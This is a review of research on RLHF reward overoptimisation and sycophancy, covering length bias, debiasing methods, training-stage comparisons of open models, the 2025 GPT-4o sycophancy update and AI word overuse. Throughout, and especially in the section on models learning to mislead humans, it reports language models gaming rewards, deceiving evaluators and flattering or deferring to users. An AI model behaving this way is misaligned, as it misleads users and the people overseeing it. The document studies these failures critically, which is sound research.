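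The fit explained 97–99% of the variation with consistent labels, and about 95% when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. This experiment doesn't cover biased annotators either, because the noise was random and the gold model was again right by definition.

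A reward model that predicts preferences more accurately doesn't always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that judge which of two stories is better. Some reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning models agreed more often with the gold model on human-written stories, but policies trained with the verdict-only models reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. When the reward model and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the reasoning model peaked at an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the verdict-only model peaked at 961.

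Written reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model learned from Reddit votes and matched them 79% of the time. A small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. The result is still a reason to avoid choosing a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, since the policy will soon write answers unlike those in the set.

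Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

### How much of the gain was length

In other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's comparisons of long answers to questions, Stack uses votes on answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one answer to be better than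 the other.

Answers became longer in every case, with the average rising from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group, so that length could not explain any remaining gain. By this measure, length accounted for 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 85%.

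The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one based only on length, and set a target length so that answers didn't grow without limit. OpenAI models simulating annotators compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's. The policies trained on length alone won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained with the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

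A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't be the whole explanation, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained policies. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the policy could lengthen its answers only by making them more descriptive, which would mean that some of the extra length was useful.

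The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded choice in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet even on WebGPT, where this preference was weakest, the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt was 0.72. The WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices correctly only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little about most comparisons. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to favour the longer answer. A weak tendency in people's choices can therefore dominate a reward model's scores if the other reasons for those choices are harder to learn.

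These experiments are good evidence that optimisation makes a rewarded feature more common, but weaker evidence about annotator bias. Longer answers may actually be better 56% of the time, and RLCD's labels did not come from annotators, though its reward model had much the same tendency to favour longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues tried several fixes. The table gives the average length in tokens and the share of comparisons won against standard PPO:

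| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before PPO | 100; 42% | 203; 42% | 59; 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230; 50% | 257; 50% | 94; 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120; 45% | 250; 45% | 97; 43% |
| Penalty for length | Training failed | Training failed | 72; 44% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128; 49% | 249; 46% | 82; 41% |
| Comparisons balanced by length | No policy result | 148; 57% | 82; 44% |
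| Extra comparisons with off-topic answers | 139; 49% | 256; 58% | 112; 44% |

No intervention worked on every dataset. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked very well on Stack, where the policy's answers became shorter and better liked. On WebGPT, the reward model was right only 53% of the time after balancing. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

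### Newer corrections for length and style

The problem persisted in later models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward in a standard reward model, even though the model's training data contained no explicit preference for length.

Many newer methods try to remove length from the reward. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one called ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality score and a length score and discards the length score before training the policy. Another, Crome, adds edited answers to the comparisons to train the reward model to distinguish better content from a change of style. Averaging several reward models has limited benefit because they often share the same errors.

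Other methods correct a reward model after training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes the part of a reward model's internal signal that tracks length. In an older reward model with a strong length bias, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) extends this kind of correction to style, including bold text and exclamation marks. It relies on AI judges to evaluate the resulting answers, and acknowledges that these judges may have similar biases.

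A reward model can still have a length bias after a correction lowers its average correlation with length. *Reward Bias Substitution* retested a published calibration method on five reward models. Across a whole set of prompts, the average correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But optimisation depends on how answers to the same prompt are scored, and within prompts the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. For three of them, the new correlation was stronger than the original one. On maths problems, all five tended to score longer answers higher, and for the four strongest this tendency was greater than before the correction.

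Even a small remaining dependence of the reward on length can matter. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) varied the strength of a length correction in training on maths problems, where the reward was a network's estimate of whether an answer was correct. The policy's answers grew longer or shorter depending on the correction's strength. With the full correction, the policy scored 29.2% on a 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 25.0% for PPO trained with every answer marked. The reward did not depend on annotators' preferences, so this is a fairly clean test of how a policy responds to length in its reward.

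Suppressing one feature can also make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong recent reward model, with penalties of different sizes for length. Comparing the largest penalty with none, the researchers found:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
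| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed the damage. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage, plausibly because caveats make answers longer and the penalty therefore discourages them.

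Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but a reward that favours brevity could also favour siding with the user. A separate analysis examined eight models' replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and prompt.

The same paper surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None had enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. Twelve reported better results from an optimised policy but did not track the other features that might have changed. The paper recommends testing a correction by optimising against the new reward from at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

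Some researchers work on the preference data or how the policy learns from it. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) compared corrections in repeated rounds of DPO. A length penalty and a length term in the DPO loss shortened answers only slightly. The paper's own method, which aims to stop preferences from drifting between rounds, did better.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, focused on cleaning the comparisons. Annotators checked a small set under strict rules, which included looking up facts with a search engine. Guided by those judgements, language models then filtered and relabelled a much larger collection, and the researchers trained on 26 million of the resulting pairs. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model is misled by style, their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 74.4, compared with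 64.7 for the group's earlier 8-billion-parameter model. By contrast, changing the loss function brought no consistent gains across benchmarks among variants of one 27-billion-parameter reward model.

This is encouraging, but RM-Bench tests reward models on fixed answers. Raychev and colleagues' results show that performance on such tests doesn't reliably predict what happens when a policy optimises against the reward model.

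### Approval without correctness

Some tasks have known correct answers, so researchers can check whether the answers people approve of are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

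The researchers trained the models with PPO. For the passages, they tried a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which roughly imitated how their annotators checked code. Annotators then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, with three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program:

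| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which treats the experiment as compelling evidence of how RLHF can go wrong, reports a drop of 1.8 points with the general reward. The annotators spent at least as long on the answers the model gave after training as on those from before, so they weren't trying less hard. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers fooled people far less often.

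The setting has limits. The models were small, and annotators had only three minutes to check arguments about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. The annotators were experienced readers and programmers, but the researchers did not test how the results would change with more time or different expertise.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later identified a more basic problem. The code cut the passages short during training, and in 86–88% of examples the remaining text didn't contain enough information to identify the right answer. The policy had little chance of earning reward by being right, so it is unsurprising that it became more persuasive instead.

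Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward. The misleading behaviour disappeared when they used a newer Llama model and made the setup somewhat more realistic, though the policy still learned little. After they also fixed the bugs, RLHF appeared to improve true performance greatly. They did not rerun the task-specific version or the programming task, but about 35% of the programming prompts were also cut short.

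The original passage results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading. They may still be relevant to tasks that a policy can't do, where it can raise the reward only by sounding right. Chandna and colleagues say they don't dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The programming experiment needs to be rerun with complete prompts, and even then the result would concern a reward for passing easy tests, which only imitates human judgement.

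*Machine Bullshit* (2025) has since reported a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, which the paper reports as a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common. On a test of political neutrality, vague, evasive wording rose by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. These trends don't show that evaluators liked the misleading passages, because answers could have become more satisfying for other reasons.

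## Comparing models before and after preference training

Optimising a policy against a reward shows what behaviour the reward can produce, but not how much of an ordinary assistant's behaviour came from preference training, because the assistant also learned from web text and example answers. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Researchers can narrow down the source of a behaviour by running the same test on the base model, the version after SFT, the version after preference training and the released version. If sycophancy rises sharply between two versions, the training between them probably caused it.

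Most developers don't publish the intermediate versions of their models, so early comparisons could use only base models and finished assistants. The most detailed evidence comes from two studies of open models in late 2026.

### Conflicting results from base models

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models short biographies in which a user states an opinion, each followed by a two-choice question on the same subject. In one, a language researcher calls recent progress in the field remarkable and asks whether most of the work is on the wrong track. A model that ignored the biography would match the user's view about half the time.

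Anthropic's larger models matched the user's stated view much more often than its smaller ones, and the rate was similar whether a model had gone through many steps of RLHF or none. Perez and colleagues found this tendency in models without RLHF worrying but perhaps expected, since web text contains many conversations between people who agree.

The blogger nostalgebraist then tried the questions about language research on OpenAI's models and got a different result. These are the average probabilities that the models gave to the answer matching the user's view:

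| Model | Training after the base model | Match with user |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | SFT, including highly rated model answers | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | SFT, including highly rated model answers | 95% |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with PPO | 93% |

In a more careful rerun in 2023, davinci and a newer base model both scored about 54%, and scores did not increase with model size. Using Anthropic's exact prompt wording made little difference. Perez also ruled out the suggestion that Anthropic's supposed base model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant. The two companies' base models seem to have behaved differently on these questions.

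The result for text-davinci-002 shows how comparing models before and after preference training can mislead. The model agreed with users almost all the time without any reinforcement learning, so the comparison would attribute its sycophancy to SFT. But Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* says the model's training examples included highly scored model answers. Annotators gave those scores, so their preferences can enter a model during SFT through the choice of examples. Those preferences may not be the cause of the sycophancy, since text-davinci-001 had the same kind of training and reached only 60% agreement.

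### Opinion surveys

The InstructGPT experiments could not show whose opinions the models had picked up. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, using questions from US opinion polls on topics from abortion to automation. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to each answer option with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups.

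Their measure accounts for how far apart the options are. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Half of a group chooses the first and half the second, while the model puts all its probability on the second. Half of the model's probability would have to move one step to match the group, a distance of 0.5. The largest possible distance is 3, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3 ≈ 0.83. The researchers averaged this figure over many questions.

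The views the models expressed differed from those of US demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a particular group did not remove the difference. Some models tuned on human feedback leaned left, expressing views closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. The models matched the views of widowed people and people aged 65 or over particularly poorly.

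Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions the models matched after preference training resembled InstructGPT's annotators, who were mostly young and had degrees. None of the annotators who answered OpenAI's survey was 65 or over, which is consistent with the models' poor match with older people. But few of them were American, and the small survey did not cover politics, religion or income. The resemblance is a reason to suspect that the annotators' opinions caused the shift, but does not establish it.

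The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. OpenAI's tuned models in the study differed in both training data and training method, and OpenAI did not release a version of text-davinci-003 from just before reinforcement learning. The political shift could have come from the example answers, the ratings used to select them, OpenAI's instructions or the reward model.

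### Three models at every stage

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose developers had published the intermediate versions: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). All three went through SFT and then preference training with DPO or a close variant. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

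The researchers ran three tests on each version:

- In SycEval, the model answers a maths or medical question, and a user then argues for a different answer, sometimes with a made-up citation. In half of the trials, the user makes the argument in a new conversation, before asking the question. The score is the share of trials in which a correct answer becomes a wrong one.
- The opinion test uses Perez and colleagues' biographies. The score is the share of answers that side with the user, so 50% is neutral.
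- ELEPHANT measures how often a model validates the user, avoids clear guidance or accepts the user's framing.

These are the scores in per cent:

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
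| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine cases, the SFT version scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained version. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of 0.3 points.

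The 92% figure includes whatever the base model already had, so it is less impressive than it sounds. On the opinion test, Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points between the base model and the preference-trained version. Preference training accounted for 7.2 of those points, or 36%, which is a substantial share, although SFT contributed more.

Which training stage matters also depends on the kind of sycophancy. SycEval scores were highest in the base models and fell by the end of SFT. ELEPHANT scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base and SFT versions, although the researchers had to discard more than half of the base models' answers as incoherent or off topic. SmolLM3's agreement with users' opinions had already reached 96% before SFT, after an extra round of training on selected data.

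OLMo 3's score for agreeing with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points in its final stage of training, a larger change than any of the nine during preference training. If rewards in the final stage depended only on checkable answers, annotators' preferences are unlikely to have caused the rise.

### What the averages leave out

The ELEPHANT scores in the table average four measures, and a small change in an average can hide large changes in behaviour. Yang and colleagues also report two measures that they left out of the average, both from posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

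On these posts, preference training raised the share of answers that avoided clear guidance from 66% to 84% for OLMo 3, and from 67% to 83% for Tülu 3. OLMo 3 also validated the person's feelings more often (88%, up from 74%) but accepted their framing less often (71%, down from 88%). SmolLM3 became less likely to validate feelings or avoid clear guidance. Preference training affected how these models treated people who were in the wrong, even though the average score hardly changed.

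SFT still had the larger effect on indirectness. Only about 10% of the OLMo 3 base model's coherent answers to the same posts were indirect, and 12% of those from Tülu 3's base model.

A small increase in agreement after SFT also doesn't show that the preference data was free of bias, because a model that already agrees with users 92% of the time can't agree much more often. Preference training could still have reduced agreement a lot if it had strongly favoured disagreement. SmolLM3's unchanged score on the opinion test suggests that its training did not strongly favour disagreement.

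Each model also comes from a single training run with its own data. The SFT and preference stages use different prompts, answers and numbers of examples, so the results describe only these three recipes. Another developer's preference data could have a larger or opposite effect.

### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which training data was responsible. Using 450 opinion questions, they compared each network's internal activity when the answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. The average difference gave them a "sycophancy direction", a pattern of activity they could add to the network or subtract from it.

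To check that the direction affected behaviour, they added it while the models answered 20 new prompts, such as one asking for praise of a weak wedding toast. An AI judge scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. OLMo 3's average barely changed, from 27 to 28, but it fell to 16 when they subtracted the direction.

The researchers then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated this direction. On average, SFT data scored higher for Tülu 3, preference data scored higher for OLMo 3, and the two scored the same for SmolLM3. But Tülu 3 was trained on 7 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many, and SmolLM3 on 43 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

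This is weaker evidence than the tests of behaviour. The number of examples doesn't reliably indicate their influence, because SFT trains a model to imitate a whole answer, while DPO focuses on the difference between two answers. For all three models, the chosen answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones, so the preference data did favour the direction.

A high score also probably doesn't always mean sycophancy. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of arithmetic problems about invented people. In one, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report, and the answer, which is not sycophantic, explains how to calculate the change in weight. The researchers found the direction using prompts that contain personal biographies, so it may partly reflect text about named people. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples often contain names and cheerful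 words such as "glad" and "fun".

### Firm answers and influential claims

Whether a user's claim changes a model's answer depends on how much influence the claim has and how firmly the model holds its answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 had separate SFT and preference-trained versions, while Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral had only base and released versions.

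The researchers gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B". They recorded the probability of each option and calculated

firmness = log(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer), without the claim;

influence = firmness − the same quantity with the claim present.

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%. Its firmness is log(80/10) = 2.08. If the claim changes the probabilities to 60% and 30%, the log ratio falls to 0.69, so the claim's influence is 1.39. The model still gives its original answer, but the same influence would have put the suggested answer ahead if the model's firmness had been below 1.39.

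Post-training increased the models' firmness by a factor of about 2 to 20. The released models typically gave their preferred option a probability of at least 89%, although they answered only 57% to 71% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The extra firmness made them less likely to change an answer when a user suggested another, even when the suggestion had as much influence as before. It would also make their wrong answers harder to correct.

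### Deference starts early, giving way comes later

The base models already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to some sources than others. Yao and colleagues made ten comparisons, including one of whether a professor had more influence than a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Across five pairs of base and released models and four sets of questions, the comparison went in the same direction before and after training in 196 of 200 cases.

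Simply mentioning an option produced much of this effect. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half as much influence as a professor's statement that the answer was B. Attributing the answer to a professor or the user added only about one point of influence in the base models, compared with two to four points in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. Deference to a named source therefore began in pretraining, but later training made it considerably stronger in some models.

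The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The researchers used the message "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no argument or alternative answer. They sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by how firmly the model held them. The three base models that could be measured dropped at most 20% of their answers in almost every group, and almost none of their firmest. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

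This behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT version showed it most often, and preference training reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, whose base model could not be measured in this test, the rate was higher after preference training than after SFT, and higher still in the final version. Yang and colleagues found the same split using SycEval: preference training lowered Tülu 3's score and raised that of OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo series. The two tests are quite different, so their agreement makes it less likely that either result is a measurement error.

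Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the models trained beyond the base stage switched to the suggested option on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. Every version of OLMo 2 after the base model changed all of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5's released model changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so training an assistant doesn't inevitably cause this failure.

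Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. Perez and colleagues tested whether models agree with a view stated in the prompt, which base models can do, while others tested how models respond to objections during a conversation. This distinction also helps explain why base models did so badly on SycEval. Users in SycEval name a wrong answer and often argue for it, and base models change their answers easily.

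The distinction doesn't explain why OpenAI's and Anthropic's base models behaved differently on the same opinion questions. Yao and colleagues also cite conflicting findings. Genadi and colleagues found that small base models abandoned about half their answers after a bare challenge, while Blank and colleagues found that the tendency to give way increased mainly during preference training. There is good evidence that SFT can produce this behaviour, but the contribution of preference training varies between models.

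Model size is another limitation. Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on base and released models with up to 72 billion parameters. Claims in the prompt influenced the larger models about as much as the smaller ones, and training made the larger models firmer too. These models had no intermediate versions, so the test could not show at which stage a change occurred. Yao and colleagues also used only the first letter of each answer, which leaves out models that reason before answering.

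### Whose preferences were in the data?

Both studies test preference optimisation, but most of the preferences seem to have come from AI systems. One of OLMo 3's four preference datasets is labelled "llm_judged", and another is labelled "delta_learning", after a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. Tülu 3's data draws on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers rated by GPT-4. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data and added pairs named after a large and a small Qwen model, which suggests that its developers treated the larger model's answer as the better one.

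If so, the small effect of preference training in these models tells us little about human annotators. An AI judge may have learned some human preferences, but it isn't necessarily swayed by flattery or an authoritative tone as people are. The results are still evidence against the general claim that preference optimisation is always the main source of sycophancy, but they don't show what would have happened if the same SFT models had been trained on comparisons from people like InstructGPT's annotators.

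In one preliminary check against human preferences, Yang and colleagues scored 1,000 pairs of replies to Reddit posts along the sycophancy direction. The reply that Reddit users preferred scored higher in 52% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. This tendency is very weak, and the doubts about what the direction measures apply here too.

The SFT data has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading AI models wrote a sizable share of it, and those models had already been through preference training. If human feedback had made one of them sycophantic, a smaller model could learn this by imitating its answers. In the comparison, the sycophancy would then appear to come from the SFT stage, even though annotators' preferences originally caused it.

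The scores of individual datasets hint that this may have happened. Tülu 3's SFT data includes No Robots and OpenAssistant, two collections of human-written answers. They scored −0.012 and −0.020 on the sycophancy direction, where zero is the average for all the training data, while the SFT data as a whole scored +0.014. However, human-written text differs from model-written text in style, which affects the scores, and some model-written datasets also scored below zero.

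Separating these explanations would require new training runs from the same base model. Researchers could train one SFT version on answers written by people and another on answers from a preference-trained assistant. They could then run DPO on each version twice, using the same pairs of answers but with human annotators choosing between them in one run and an AI judge in the other. A difference between the SFT versions would show how much sycophancy a model can inherit by imitation, and a difference between the human-judged and AI-judged models would show what the human annotators had added.

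## Evidence from deployed systems

Studies of open models leave out the assistants that most people use. Outsiders learn about these assistants from the text they produce and from companies' own accounts of failures. This evidence can show that a behaviour reached users, and sometimes how widely. It is much weaker for identifying causes, because companies tend to change several parts of training together and have not published experiments that remove one reward signal at a time.

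### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Two days later, the company decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

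*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the GPT‑4o update, puts ChatGPT's weekly audience, and so the update's potential reach, at 500 million people. OpenAI did not publish rates of sycophancy before and after the update, so the size of the change is unclear.

OpenAI's first, brief explanation was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, from 2 May, was more detailed. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably added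 to the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changes that look harmless separately could have this effect together. Suppose the existing rewards score agreeing with a mistaken user 0.5 points below correcting them, and two changes each raise the relative score of agreeing by 0.3 points. Either change alone leaves correcting 0.2 points ahead. With both, agreeing is 0.1 points ahead, so optimisation starts to increase agreement with mistaken users instead of reducing it.

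This account is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI has not published the obvious test, which would be to retrain the same model without the ratings, then without each of the other changes. It also did not say what the primary signal was. If the signal came mainly from paid annotators' comparisons, their preferences were restraining sycophancy while users' ratings encouraged it, which would count against the usual explanation of sycophancy. If it came from an AI judge applying OpenAI's written principles, we can learn little about paid annotators from the episode.

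### Ratings from users

Paid annotators compare answers under written instructions, whereas a ChatGPT user rates a single answer to their own question, by their own standard, and only if they choose to. A user who gets a sympathetic but mistaken answer may never see a better one. Users who rate answers may also differ from those who don't.

OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes it useful for finding faults. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret because it could mean that the answer was correct or that it was pleasant to read. Ryan Lowe, a lead author of the InstructGPT paper who had since left OpenAI, said that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" and doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

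Lowe took this to be the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on the ratings. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had the same impression and was surprised, because the company had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years. But in its first account, OpenAI described using the ratings as part of how it normally teaches models to apply its principles. It may have used them in another form before, or given them less weight.

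### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. It was therefore assessing the update partly with the same kind of feedback it had added to the training, a weakness shared by InstructGPT's win rates.

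Some expert testers said before release that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about changes in tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. The company released the model on the strength of favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

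OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial stage for users, and explain its updates more fully. It also planned to revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, though it did not promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings as a reward. Of these changes, the revised use of feedback addresses the suspected cause most directly, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure, and someone who gets bad advice may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

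### Why does ChatGPT "delve"?

The GPT-4o update was live for only a few days. Odd word choices have lasted much longer, and researchers can count them without a company's help. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for words that had suddenly become more common in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They kept those with no obvious explanation, such as a new disease, that ChatGPT also overused when it rewrote abstracts from 2020. This left 21 words. Here are four of them, in occurrences per million words:

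| Word | PubMed, 2020 | PubMed, 2024 | Written by GPT-3.5 | Written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 0.2 | 14.4 | 183 | 23 |
| underscores | 4.5 | 45.2 | 60 | 1,049 |
| intricate | 6.2 | 44.2 | 163 | 316 |
| emphasizing | 8.3 | 41.3 | 138 | 368 |

The effect extends beyond ChatGPT into the scientific literature and is widespread across languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists overused words for each language it covers.

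Juzek and Ward considered several causes of the overuse. The 21 words are rare in Wikipedia, news text and scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT, so a model that reproduced the frequencies in such text would not overuse them. The researchers then compared two versions of Llama 2, a base model and a chat model that had been through fine-tuning and RLHF. Human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were about equally predictable to the base model, but the rewrites were clearly more predictable to the chat model. This suggests that some part of the later training contributes to the overuse, but the comparison can't separate the effect of imitation in fine-tuning from that of preferences in RLHF. The rewrites also differ from the originals in more than these 21 words.

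To test preferences directly, the researchers asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. The result was inconclusive. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, mainly because they disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence. They may have already associated the word with AI. The researchers also acknowledge a flaw in the design, since telling ChatGPT to include words such as "surpasses" can produce a worse abstract.

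### A second experiment

Juzek and Ward (2025) used a better design in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and released versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue the same abstracts, and recorded which words the released version used more. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They then generated hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and picked 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. They left out "delve" and other words already notorious for overuse.

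One study recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workforce that AI companies often hire. Nearly half were excluded, mostly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices and picked the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

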